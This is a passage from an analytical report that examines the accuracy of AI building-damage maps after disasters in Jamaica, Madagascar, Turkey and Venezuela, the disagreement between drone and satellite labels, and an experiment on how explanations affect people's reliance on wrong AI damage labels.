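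Cloud hid about 28% of the footprints in Montego Bay (17,000 of 61,000) and 59% of those in Black River (65,000 of 110,000). The 96% recall applies only to buildings in view. If damage was as common under the cloud as outside it, the map flagged about 39% of all the damaged buildings in Black River. A responder who reads "unknown" as "intact" would miss most of the rest. Waiting for another satellite pass can help. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, cloud blocked the lab's first images of Mandalay, but a satellite got a clear view a few hours later (Fortune, 2025).

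An estimated 31,000 buildings larger than 50 square metres were damaged in Black River, with an interval from 26,000 to 37,000. If that is 62% of all buildings in that size range, there were about 50,000, but only about 45,000 footprints of any size were clear of cloud. Rounding might explain the difference. If it doesn't, the estimate assumes that some buildings hidden by cloud were damaged at the same rate as the visible ones, which a sample of visible buildings cannot test.

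*Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish*, from the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), gives a far lower count of 314 destroyed and 1,183 damaged buildings. It covers only the village, using a single WorldView-2 satellite image from 29 October, so the two totals do not contradict each other.

Error rates can change between two maps of the same city. After Cyclone Gezani struck Toamasina, Madagascar, the lab trained one model on an image from 15 February 2026 and another on an image from 29 March. The first had 97% recall and 79% precision, and the second had 83% recall and 87% precision. The lab estimated that the share of buildings damaged fell from 55% to 43%. Combined with the recall and precision scores, those estimates imply that the share flagged as damaged fell further, from about 68% to 41%. More than half of the apparent recovery would therefore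 come from the change in the models' errors. The March image also covered less of the city, so even the smaller fall may not reflect repairs. Robinson and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive only.

### The health facilities in Turkey

In Jamaica and Madagascar, the lab that made the maps also reported their error rates. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, independently tested one of the lab's maps. After the earthquakes of February 2023, the lab and its partners had worked with Turkey's disaster agency to map four cities. Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Turkey Earthquake Report*, estimated that 3,849 buildings were damaged or destroyed. The model used for this mapping was trained first on xBD and then on labels for each area's images, so it was a predecessor of HASTE's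 model.

Ramachandran and colleagues laid the map over the locations of hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. They had reference labels for the 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres, 38 sites in all. Only seven of these were damaged, and the map flagged three of them. That gives a sensitivity (recall) of 43%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 82%. The map wrongly flagged two of the 31 intact sites, which gives a specificity of 94%.

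All three damaged facilities it found were hospitals, and all four it missed were dialysis centres. Two members of the study team made the reference labels for the hospitals from satellite images, while the labels for the dialysis centres were based on information from the Turkish Nephrological Institute about their condition on the ground. Sensitivity was therefore 100% against the satellite-based labels and 0% against the ground-based ones.

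Ramachandran and colleagues think the likely reason for the difference is that hospitals are larger and stand further from their neighbours. The reference labels may also explain part of it, but seven buildings are too few to tell. The HASTE report describes the study as validation against ground truth, which is correct only for the dialysis centres.

The researchers counted a facility as damaged if the model marked more than 40% of its outline as damaged. After a 2023 tornado in Mississippi, the lab had used a threshold of more than 0%. A lower threshold in Turkey could not have reduced sensitivity, but it might have produced more false alarms. Ramachandran and colleagues call the 40% threshold a best estimate and want future work to test others.

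They compared the Microsoft map with a map by Google and the World Food Programme that had the same sensitivity and slightly higher specificity. Across all 492 facilities, including pharmacies, the two maps agreed about 91% of the time. But both marked most facilities as intact, so they would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.32, conventionally "fair". The published counts imply that 59 facilities were flagged by at least one map, but only 13 by both.

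#### Rubble outside the outline

Robinson and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to how the map matched pixels to building footprints. When a block of flats collapses sideways, much of it lands in the street. The calculation uses only pixels inside the original footprint, so rubble in the street adds nothing to the building's damage fraction. HASTE now also calculates the fraction for areas extending 10 and 20 metres beyond the footprint. This should catch more collapses, though in a dense street the wider area will also include rubble from neighbouring buildings.

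The study's review of errors suggests other causes. Its authors inspected 50 facilities on satellite images, and in 13 cases Microsoft's outline had merged several buildings into one. If a collapsed building fills a third of a merged outline, the damage fraction cannot exceed about 33%, so at a threshold of 40% the building counts as intact. The authors judged a damage label wrong in 11 cases, and in six of these one or both models had missed a completely destroyed building. Training on more images of rubble might fix those six errors, but it would not separate the merged outlines.

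#### Scoring by area

Ramachandran and colleagues then assessed damage by area instead of by building. They divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, calculated the share of damaged buildings in each, and counted a facility as likely damaged if its cell was in the quarter with the highest shares. Sensitivity for the Microsoft map rose to 71%, or five of the seven, and specificity fell to 87%, or 27 of the 31. Kappa for the two maps rose slightly, to 0.38.

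This way, a collapsed clinic that the model misses can still be flagged because of damage to its neighbours. The flag now means that the clinic is in a badly hit area, which is useful for deciding where to send a field hospital but much less useful for deciding whether the clinic can open. A collapse in an otherwise intact district becomes harder to find, and classifiers already tend to miss those. The method also correctly flags just two more facilities, while adding two false alarms.

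### Damage that an overhead sample cannot find

After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, the lab measured one map's accuracy twice. First, analysts labelled 250 randomly chosen buildings from the satellite image, which gave 96% precision and 74% recall. Later, American Red Cross teams assessed 909 addresses on the ground, and the lab matched 830 of them to buildings on the map. Robinson and colleagues report that this second check gave 86% precision and 80% recall.

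The share of wrong flags had risen from 4% to 14%. Some of this increase may come from the definition of damage. The comparison with the ground visits counted only "major damage" and "destroyed", so a flag on a house with minor damage became a false alarm. Leaving out slight damage, which is hard to see from above, could also explain why recall went up. The matching also added errors, because some address points fell on roads. Still, the results from the image sample differed from those on the ground by up to ten percentage points, even though this was a tornado, whose damage a satellite can often see.

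An earthquake can wreck a building but leave its roof whole. Suppose the ground floor of an apartment block collapses and the floors above drop but stay almost level. The analyst sees an undamaged roof on the satellite image and labels the block intact as a training example, so the model learns to classify such roofs as intact. If the block also appears in the validation sample, the analyst labels it intact again, and HASTE counts the model's prediction as correct.

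A hypothetical earthquake shows how large the error could be. Of 1,000 buildings, 200 are damaged, but only 120 of those have damage visible from above. The model flags 115 of the 120. Recall in the validation report will be about 96%, although the model has found only 115 of the 200 damaged buildings, or 58%. A larger sample makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval around the wrong number. A second analyst looking at the same image would not correct the error. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that, without field data, their precision and recall measure agreement with an expert's reading of the image.

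### Venezuela, June 2026

Two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. The lab mapped about 210 square kilometres of the coast around La Guaira using five optical satellite scenes from three companies. Of 72,162 buildings, the model flagged 8,410 as damaged and cloud hid 3,004, according to Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones tras los terremotos*. Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used the analysis to decide where to send aid first, according to a Microsoft report summarised in Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). An engineer on the project warned of false positives and false negatives in RTVE's *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados* (2026).

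The HASTE report gives no precision or recall for Venezuela, so the true number of visibly damaged buildings could be higher or lower than the 8,410 flagged. Where two scenes overlapped, the lab merged duplicate buildings but kept a record, attached to each building, of any disagreement between the scenes for later review. The Jamaican maps are not reported to include such a record. It lets a reviewer go straight to the disputed buildings, which the whole-map confidence charts in Florida did not allow. Agreement between scenes is weaker evidence, because two overhead images can miss the same broken ground floor.

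The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), which organises volunteer mapping, had volunteers check some of Microsoft's flags. It combined them with flags from its own classifier and showed the flagged areas to volunteers through an app called MapSwipe. According to HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas*, several volunteers look at each area, and if more than half mark it damaged, the damage counts as confirmed. All other areas are labelled "uncertain", as there is no "intact" verdict. Because the volunteers see only flagged areas, they cannot find damage that both classifiers missed. They also know that software has flagged every area they see, which may encourage some of them to agree.

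In its dataset, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, the team warns that damage in Caracas is largely inside buildings or in weak lower storeys and does not show from directly above. The team therefore offers its Caracas layer only as a screening aid for human review. Reviewers would have to inspect the buildings from the street.

Other totals for the same earthquakes cover different ground:

- The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's own classifier, working from optical images of La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda, labelled 6,741 buildings damaged. Without those it graded "minor", the total is 1,538.
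- ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes* cites more than 3,000 damaged buildings from the Copernicus service, whose experts read satellite images. EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela* lists 13 areas in that activation.
- Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek estimated 58,870 for the whole affected region from Sentinel-1 radar data of 25 June, as The Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* reports. NASA, which released the figure, described it as preliminary and not yet validated, according to Zol FM.

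The radar total is seven times Microsoft's, but it covers a much larger region, and radar detects different changes than photographs show. Only comparing the two estimates for the same buildings could show which is more accurate.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) first estimated the rubble at 1.2 million tonnes, using satellite images, AI and building outlines. By mid-July, sharper images and field checks had led it to raise the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes. UNDP's *The power of data* reports both figures but does not separate the effect of the sharper images from that of the field checks, so the increase does not measure hidden damage.

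A validation sample also leaves out places the map doesn't cover. In the OpenStreetMap forum thread *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a volunteer compared 109 places on the La Guaira coast with the areas covered by the Microsoft map, Copernicus's damage grading and a volunteer mapping project. Forty-two were outside all three, and the volunteer found four more such places further west, near the epicentre of the larger earthquake. New satellite images soon covered 29 of the 46, but analysts still had no image to label for the other 17. These included the town of Tucacas, where the press had reported that a five-storey building had collapsed.

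## When drone, satellite and ground views disagree

A reviewer who has only the classifier's image cannot find damage that the image does not show. A sharper image or a visit to the building can reveal more. Responders sometimes have several views of one street, but those views can support different labels, and the reviewer then has to decide which label to believe.

### Drone and satellite labels for the same buildings

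In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared damage labels from drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings, taken around the time of Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The labels differed for 29.02% of the buildings.

The drone images came from an existing labelled dataset. The group found satellite images of the same ground, taken between five days before the drone flight and two days after it. It used the same building outlines for both, which avoids comparing a house with its neighbour, though an outline can still be misaligned with one of the images, as CLARKE's was at Dekle Beach. Annotators labelled the satellite images on the Joint Damage Scale without seeing the drone images, and reviewers corrected their work. The group left out one site where the flooding looked very different in the two sources. The result mostly describes Hurricane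 Ian, which accounts for 90% of the buildings.

Each building had about two satellite labels on average, so the group had to choose which to compare with the drone label. The 29.02% disagreement rate comes from choosing a satellite label that matched the drone label wherever one existed, so it is the lowest rate the data allow. The labels differed for 32% of buildings when the group used the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, which is nearer to what a responder would have. Choosing a mismatched label wherever possible gave 36%.

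The drone labels showed more damage than the satellite labels. Both sets had similar numbers of "destroyed" buildings, but the satellite labels included over 20% more undamaged buildings and far fewer with minor or major damage. The paper reports a 120–133% shortfall for major damage, presumably as a percentage of the smaller satellite total, since a shortfall cannot exceed 100% of the drone total. If so, the drone images produced more than twice as many "major damage" labels as the satellite images.

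Individual buildings show the same shift. Among those labelled "minor damage" in drone images, 1.32 times as many were labelled "no damage" in satellite images as "minor damage". Among those labelled "major damage" in drone images, 2.38 times as many were given a lower level in satellite images as stayed at "major damage".

Resolution probably explains much of this. A satellite pixel in the audit covered 30 to 64 centimetres, which is too coarse to show a missing roof tile but fine enough to show a flattened house. A reviewer with only a satellite image should therefore doubt "no damage" and "minor damage" more than "destroyed". A reviewer who checks a drone map against a satellite image may mark damaged houses as undamaged because the damage is too small to see in the satellite image.

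Inconsistent labelling could cause some of the disagreement. The group compared 16,261 pairs of satellite labels for the same buildings and found that 7.4% differed, about a quarter of the lowest disagreement rate between drone and satellite labels. This figure probably underestimates how much people differ when they label independently, because the review committee looked at all the satellite views of a building together before settling their labels, which would tend to make them more alike. The drone labels were reviewed separately. Still, random inconsistency is unlikely to explain why the satellite labels lean so strongly towards less damage.

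The group could not establish which labels were right because it had no ground inspections for these buildings. The two sets' totals differ so much that at least one set must misdescribe the storm damage. Both could be wrong, because damage from flooding or storm surge may not show from above. There is also no agreed way to convert ground inspectors' damage scales into the Joint Damage Scale. The group found only two earlier comparisons with ground visits, and both tested automated labels. One was the lab's check in Rolling Fork. The other covered 172 buildings inspected after the 2020 explosion in Beirut, where damage scores from radar correlated with the inspectors' findings.

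### How often a second look changes a label

*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, adds evidence on the human part of the disagreement. It tracked 74,128 building labels through two rounds of review. The first labels came from 187 annotators, 179 of them school students, who typically spent two seconds or less on each outline. One reviewer then checked each image tile, and a committee discussed the results and set the final labels.

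| Image source | Typical pixel size | First labels that differed from the final ones | Labels the committee changed after one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | Unknown (first labels not kept) | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 36.95% | 20.86% |

The committee changed a fifth of the satellite labels after a reviewer had checked every tile. Where reviewers had changed an annotator's label, the committee kept the new label in 77.2% of cases and restored the annotator's in 10.4%. It more often changed labels that reviewers had left alone, replacing 20.3% of those. This resembles over-reliance, although the labels came from students instead of a classifier and nobody checked the committee's decisions on the ground.

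It is hard to be confident that the committee's changes to the satellite labels are correct, because they tended to go in the opposite direction from the changes single reviewers had made earlier. When single reviewers moved a label up or down the damage scale, they lowered it 74.3% of the time, whereas the committee raised 63.2% of the labels it moved.

The images may not be the only reason the rates are higher for satellites, since the three sources also covered different disasters and had different annotators. The reviewers and the committee saw a label before making their own judgement, so the rates don't measure agreement between independent assessors, who might differ more. Manzini and colleagues left measuring independent agreement to future work.

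None of these figures measures how often professional analysts agree with one another. In the 2025 audit, Manzini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study measuring how far people agree when they label damage from images. The closest figure for experts comes from samples of xBD, in which they judged 2–3% of labels wrong. That is far below the 20.86% here, although both projects used satellite images and the same damage scale. The xBD annotators, however, also had images from before the disaster, which make damage easier to recognise. A committee that debates each building may also question labels that an expert checking a sample would accept, so the 2–3% could understate how many reference labels are open to dispute.

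### Hurricane Laura and the refusal of remote inspections

Wrong labels can do serious harm when officials act on them without a visit. Manzini and colleagues cite Hurricane Laura, which hit south-west Louisiana in August 2020. In their account, drone images replaced ground inspections in Lake Charles, and people working without a classifier mislabelled the damage. The errors led to the demolition of repairable houses at great cost to residents and agencies, and the agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

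They attribute this to the National Academies' 296-page *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), without giving a page number. Its passage on virtual inspections is much less specific and does not mention drones, demolished houses, Laura or Lake Charles. Local officials said they "intended to eliminate future virtual home and building inspections" because inaccurate remote inspections in 2020–2021 had caused complications, costs and delays.

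The evidence for this is what people said at panel sessions. The National Academies committee met 30 people in Lake Charles in December 2022, more than two years after the storm. The committee warned that too little time had passed to tell whether communities would act on the lessons they described, so an intention to drop virtual inspections does not show that anyone did.

Other records confirm that remote inspections were common. On 8 September 2020, twelve days after Laura's landfall, FEMA's *New Process* (2020) announced that because of COVID-19 they would be the main form of inspection for Louisiana applicants still waiting for one, and called them "comparable to traditional, in-person inspections". FEMA's *Virtual Home Inspections Offered After Winter Storm* (2021) reports that the agency was still using virtual inspections the following March, including in Calcasieu Parish, where Lake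 Charles is. But the National Academies describe FEMA staff and insurance adjusters working from owners' photographs, which are quite different from drone images. At the Alabama panels, FEMA's representative and some other panellists disagreed sharply about whether the same practice had helped or hindered claims there.

After Hurricane Laura, the US Army Corps of Engineers used drone, satellite and aircraft images to decide which homes qualified for temporary roof coverings, according to the U.S. Army's *Blue Roof recipients witness USACE innovation*. That is a very different decision from which homes to demolish.

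Dissatisfaction with remote inspections is therefore reasonably well documented, but the demolitions and the drones' role in the dissatisfaction should be treated as unconfirmed. Some apparent errors may also have been new damage, since Hurricane Delta struck the same weakened buildings six weeks after Laura.

If the fuller account is right, officials first over-trusted the images by letting them replace visits, and then rejected remote inspection altogether. Whether that rejection was under-trust depends on what the inspections were for. Suppose a county inspects 1,000 houses remotely and 5% of the judgements are wrong. If it uses them to decide which houses to visit first, about 50 houses end up in the wrong place in the queue. If it uses them to decide which houses to demolish, it could wrongly destroy up to 50 homes, so insisting on a visit first is sensible. But refusing to look at images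 in the first days, when roads are blocked and there may be no other information, would be under-trust.

The Louisiana and Alabama panels were discussing inspections of individual homes, which can determine how much aid a family receives. Refusing to do these remotely seems sound, although a ban without exceptions would cause trouble in another pandemic. The Corps had a narrower rule of sending someone to the house when the image was unclear. This works well for roofs, which overhead images show best, but would work less well for flooded rooms or a cracked ground-floor wall, which even a clear image can miss.

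Manzini and colleagues also worry that responders could reject a classifier during an operation. Staff would then have to leave other work to review large numbers of images by hand, which would delay decisions.

### Scoring a reviewer against a faulty reference

We can call a rejection under-trust only if we know how accurate the system was, and that requires reliable reference labels. Counts of over-reliance and under-reliance also depend on these labels. If a reference label is wrong, a reviewer who correctly rejects the classifier's label can be scored as mistaken.

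In the invented town, the classifier labelled 935 buildings correctly and 65 incorrectly. Suppose those counts came from comparing its labels with satellite-based reference labels, and ground visits later show that 100 of the reference labels were wrong. The classifier learned from labels of the same kind, so it made the same mistake on 80 of those 100 buildings.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
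|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 855 | 45 |
| Reference wrong | 20 | 80 |

The classifier made 125 actual errors. A reviewer who has visited every building corrects all 125 and keeps the 875 correct labels, which produces a perfect map. Scored against the satellite labels, though, this reviewer appears to have rejected 80 of 935 correct labels (an under-reliance rate of 8.6%) and accepted 20 of 65 wrong ones (an over-reliance rate of 31%), so the perfect map appears to have 100 errors. A reviewer who approved everything unread would leave all 125 actual errors in place but get a better score, because the map would appear to have only 65.

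The false under-reliance comes from the 80 errors that the classifier and the reference share. If each had made as many errors as before, but independently, they would have shared only about 12. The perfect reviewer's apparent under-reliance would then fall below 2%, but apparent over-reliance would rise to about 44%, because many of the classifier's supposed mistakes would be mistakes in the reference.

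Shared errors are likely in damage assessment because developers usually train and test a classifier on labels from the same kind of image. The drone and satellite audit suggests how large the effect could be. A reviewer who reproduced the drone labels exactly would disagree with the closest satellite labels on 32% of buildings, usually by reporting more damage. That reviewer would seem to overestimate damage if scored against the satellite labels. The audit cannot show whether the score would be unfair, because the drone labels may also be wrong. The map's recall in the Turkish health-facility study also differed sharply between sites with satellite-based and ground-based reference labels.

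Researchers could avoid choosing between drone and satellite labels by scoring reviewers only on buildings where the two agree. In the audit, that would exclude about a third of all buildings and at least 70% of those with a drone label of major damage. The score would then depend mostly on intact and destroyed buildings, which are easier to judge. Visiting a random sample of the buildings where the labels differ would be slower, but it could show which source is more reliable at each damage level. Manzini and colleagues list a comparison with ground assessments as future work.

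## An experiment on judging building damage with AI advice

None of the deployments described so far recorded how often reviewers accepted wrong labels. Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, measured this in an online experiment with satellite images from xBD. They asked whether an explanation helps people notice a wrong damage label, and concluded that causal explanations help more than the three other kinds they tested. Participants gave up correct judgements to follow wrong labels, but the evidence that causal explanations help more is much weaker, mainly because each kind of explanation came with a different image.

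### How people explain their own damage labels

Software that explains an image classifier often draws a heatmap over the parts of the image that most affected the result. But in an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas, cited by Morrison and colleagues, heatmaps did not make people more accurate when they predicted ages with a model's help. Morrison's team therefore began by finding out how people explain a damage label to one another, and first described this work in *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (2021).

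The team recruited 60 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants trained for 13 minutes on average, using pairs of satellite images from before and after a disaster, and had to correct their mistakes before moving on. They then judged ten new pairs on the Joint Damage Scale. For each pair, they marked their evidence on the images and wrote an explanation. The team asked them to convince other participants that their judgement was correct.

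Two researchers sorted the explanations into six strategies. Four were common enough to test:

| Strategy | How the explanation works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Argues from a disaster to the damage, or from the damage to a disaster | There are signs of flooding, so the flood probably affected the building |
| Before and after | Compares the two images | The building in the first image is missing from the second |
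| Extent | Judges how much of the building is damaged | The building has lost most of its roof but is not completely destroyed |
| Whole scene | Refers to other damaged structures or the state of the area | One building has disappeared, but the others are unharmed |

Before-and-after comparisons were the most common, perhaps because the screen showed the two images side by side. The researchers disagreed most about causal explanations, which one counted 88 times and the other 57. The second study used only explanations that both researchers had assigned to the same strategy.

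### Explanations presented as AI output

The second study had 60 new participants from the same website, who went through the same training. The team told them that an AI system was giving them advice, but the labels, marks and explanations all came from people in the first study. The team could therefore test each kind of explanation without building software to produce it.

Each participant judged four image pairs, and judged each pair five times as more advice appeared:

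| Stage | What the participant could see |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two images |
| 2 | The images and a damage label |
| 3 | Also marks on the images showing where to look |
| 4 | Also a short note on each mark |
| 5 | Also an overall explanation of the label |

At every stage, participants chose a damage level, placed a pin on the damage and rated their confidence. They first judged the images without advice, so the team could tell who later abandoned a correct answer.

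The advice gave the right label and the right location for one of the four pairs, the right label and a partly right location for another, the right label but the wrong location for a third, and the wrong label for the last. The team divided the participants into four groups of 15 and gave each group a different combination of strategies and conditions. So the 15 people who saw a wrong label with a causal explanation were not the same 15 who saw one with a before-and-after comparison.

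### When the label was wrong

Some participants chose the right damage level at stage 1 but dropped it as soon as they saw the wrong label. One switched from "minor damage", the correct level, to "destroyed" after seeing that label, and wrote of having "looked even harder for a destroyed building". This is a clear case of over-reliance, because the participant had already read the image correctly.

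Morrison and colleagues report that accuracy fell with the before-and-after, extent and whole-scene explanations. With the causal explanation, accuracy rose steeply at stage 4, when the notes appeared. One participant had followed the wrong label but disagreed with the reasoning in the notes and went back to their original, correct answer.

The team shows accuracy at each stage only on a chart, and its tables give p-values for the changes between stages. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the strategies had the same effect. The table below compares the causal explanation with each of the others when the label was wrong.

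| Causal explanation compared with | Change in accuracy, stage 2 to 5 | Change in agreement with the wrong label, stage 2 to 5 | Change in agreement with the wrong label, stage 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.871 |
| Extent | 0.035 | 0.140 | 0.264 |
| Whole scene | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

The team based its main conclusion on the first column, which starts at stage 2, after participants had already seen the wrong label. When the team measured the change in accuracy from stage 1 instead, the four strategies did not differ significantly (p = 0.67). They still differed in agreement with the wrong label when measured from stage 1, but the causal explanation was clearly better than only the whole-scene one.

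Accuracy and agreement with the advice can change separately because the scale has four levels. For example, a participant who switches from one wrong level to a different wrong level given in the advice now agrees with it but is no less accurate.

Starting from stage 2 is reasonable if the question is whether to add explanations to a map, since a map reviewer usually sees the label and the building together. The causal explanation may have helped people recover after the wrong label misled them. But given the stage 1 result, there is little evidence that these people ended up better off, relative to their own first judgements, than people who read the other explanations.

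### When the label was right but the location was wrong

The causal explanation did worse when the label was right but the marks were in the wrong place. Between stages 2 and 5, it drew participants' pins away from the real damage more than the before-and-after and extent explanations did (p = 0.019 for each), but its difference from the whole-scene explanation was not significant (p = 0.275). Several participants moved their pins when the marks appeared, and confidence rose strongly at the same time.

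Most of this drop happened at stage 3, so the marks must have misled participants, who did not see the notes with the causal argument until stage 4. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people who argue causally tend to mark possible causes, and that these marks attract attention. This is plausible, because the first study asked people to mark evidence and did not explicitly ask them to mark the damaged building. But it means the result is more about where people draw marks than how they argue.

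A misplaced building outline, like those at Dekle Beach, could mislead a map reviewer in the same way, because the damage inside it may belong to the house next door.

A mark in the wrong place could also affect later judgements. Morrison and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to associate the wrong features with a correct damage level. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations reduced the joint performance of people and AI, and led people to reason less well once they no longer had AI support. This makes the concern credible, but Morrison and colleagues did not test whether a misleading mark on one damage image affected judgements of the next.

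### One image for each explanation

In both conditions, the team used a different image for each strategy. The numbers below identify images in xBD.

| Strategy | Image with a wrong label | Image with a right label and wrong location |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Santa Rosa wildfire 246 | Hurricane Florence 22 |
| Before and after | Hurricane Florence 147 | Mexico earthquake 8 |
| Extent | Midwest flooding 429 | Midwest flooding 96 |
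| Whole scene | Midwest flooding 76 | Hurricane Michael 530 |

The 15 people who saw a wrong label with a causal explanation therefore all saw the image of the Santa Rosa wildfire, and nobody saw it with a wrong label and a different explanation. If they recovered better than the other groups, either the explanation or the image could be the reason.

The images differed a good deal in difficulty. In the first study, participants were most accurate on the two wildfire images, including Santa Rosa, because the fires had burnt the buildings to the ground. Midwest flooding 429, which came with the extent explanation, was one of the two hardest images. It showed several structures, and no participant in that study correctly located the damaged one. A person who can see that a house has burnt down might reject any argument, causal or not, for a lower damage level.

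Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the explanations from those of the images, because they wanted explanations that each used a single strategy and the first study did not produce enough of these for every image. To allow for differences in difficulty, they compared changes between stages instead of final scores.

This removes differences in starting accuracy, but people can also recover from a wrong label more easily on an easy image. Suppose 14 of 15 people judge an easy image correctly, six of them then follow a wrong label, and all six return to their first answer after reading a weak explanation. On a hard image, four of 15 are right at first, one of them follows the wrong label, and that person doesn't return to the first answer. From stage 2 to stage 5, the number of correct answers rises by six on the easy image and doesn't change on the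 hard one. From stage 1 to stage 5, it doesn't change on the easy image and falls by one on the hard one. These numbers are invented, but they show the same pattern as the published tests, with a large difference from stage 2 and almost none from stage 1, and this pattern could arise even if the explanations were equally good.

The result for wrong locations has a similar weakness. The before-and-after explanation was shown with Mexico earthquake 8, the other very hard image, and again nobody in the first study had located the damage correctly. If hardly anyone in the second study had found it by stage 2, accuracy could not fall much, and the causal explanation would look worse by comparison. Participants in the second study may have done better, since the team explicitly asked them to pin the damage.

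The wrong-label advice also differed in other ways. The causal version marked the right location, but the whole-scene version marked the wrong one, and a third of the participants who saw it ended up agreeing with that location. The extent and whole-scene explanations both came with flood images. The Joint Damage Scale barely separates minor from major flood damage, so some participants who accepted a "wrong" label for these images may have made a reasonable judgement. Because there was only one image per strategy, a mistaken reference label in xBD could reverse the result for a whole group.

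In the condition where the label was right and the location was partly right, the causal and extent explanations appeared with the same image, Hurricane Florence 22. The groups that saw them did not differ significantly in how far they came to agree with the marked location (p = 0.90). This comparison is cleaner than any in the wrong-label condition, but because the label was right, it cannot show whether causal explanations help people resist a wrong one.

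Causal explanations might work because the reader can check them against the image. If an explanation attributes the damage to a flood, the reader can look for water and reject the explanation if there is none. But a before-and-after comparison is just as easy to check, since a reader who is told that half the roof has gone can look at the roof. Either causal explanations have some further advantage, or the easy wildfire image produced the result. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing all four explanations on the same images, which would help to decide between these possibilities.

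### Small groups and many tests

With 15 people in a group, one person's answer changes the group's score by 6.7 percentage points. If 10 of the 15 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 85%, so finding no significant difference between two strategies is weak evidence that they work equally well. In the wrong-label condition, each strategy was also represented by only one explanation by one writer, so an unusually good or bad explanation could have affected the strategy's result.

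The appendix gives 32 p-values for comparisons across all four strategies, covering four conditions, several measures and two pairs of stages. If the strategies had no effect, about 1.6 of the 32 would be expected to fall below 0.05. A strict correction for the number of tests would require p to be below about 0.0016. The main result for accuracy with a wrong label, at 0.001, would meet that threshold, but the result for wrong locations, at 0.01, would not. This correction is stricter than necessary because many of the tests overlap. The wrong-label result suggests that those groups really differed, but it cannot show whether the explanations or the images caused the difference.

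The appendix also appears to contain a copying error. When the label is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing, so both measures should give the same p-value. But for the condition with the right label and right location, between stages 2 and 5, one table gives 0.511 and another gives 0.005. The 0.005 was probably copied from the table for stages 1 to 5, where it also appears. The error does not affect the accuracy tests for wrong labels.

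All participants saw explanations. No group saw only a label and then judged the image three more times, so some of the recovery could have come from looking at the image for longer. Morrison and colleagues can compare explanations with each other, but they cannot show how much more an explanation helps than asking someone to look again.

### How map review differs from the experiment

Participants took about 29 minutes to judge four image pairs, or about seven minutes per pair. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 50 hours to check the 415 buildings that CLARKE labelled after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. A reviewer with a few seconds for each building would have little time to read an explanation and check it for flaws.

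Participants also had to enter a judgement at every stage, so disagreeing with the label took little more effort than accepting it. A map reviewer, however, can often accept a label by doing nothing. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators checking an AI system's suggestions made fewer corrections when they had to supply the correct value themselves, and that those more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors. If map reviewers also make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort, over-reliance could be more common in their work than in Morrison's experiment.

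Every image contained a damaged building, so the experiment could not measure how often people accept a false alarm on an intact one. To keep the task simple for beginners, the team also left out images in which the damaged buildings had different levels of damage. Reviewers of real maps have to deal with both false alarms and mixed damage levels.

Causal explanations could be especially misleading where damage is scattered. Some people in the first study inferred damage from the surroundings, reasoning for instance that a building was probably damaged because the area had flooded. Guo and colleagues found that classifiers can make a similar inference. A causal explanation for such a label might be true of the neighbourhood but wrong about the building. The reviewer would see the floodwater or burnt trees in the image and could take them as confirming the label.

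The participants were crowdworkers, not disaster professionals, although the team consulted some professionals informally when designing the task. The team chose crowdworkers because people can learn the task quickly and because some disaster-mapping projects already use volunteers. The results therefore apply more directly to volunteers on an app such as MapSwipe than to Florida's data manager, who knew how the classifier worked. People with more knowledge of AI may use explanations differently. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that people with this knowledge were better at matching images but engaged less with the explanations, using them mainly to verify a match. That task did not involve damage, so the finding is a reason to test professionals separately but cannot predict how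 they would do.

### Later studies

Morrison and colleagues called for a larger experiment and suggested recruiting disaster professionals. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or a replication with crowdworkers. Two of the original researchers have continued to study faulty explanations, but with other images. *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, paired right and wrong names of bird species with right and wrong descriptions of the birds. This design separates errors in the label from errors in the explanation, which the wrong-label condition in the damage study did not do.

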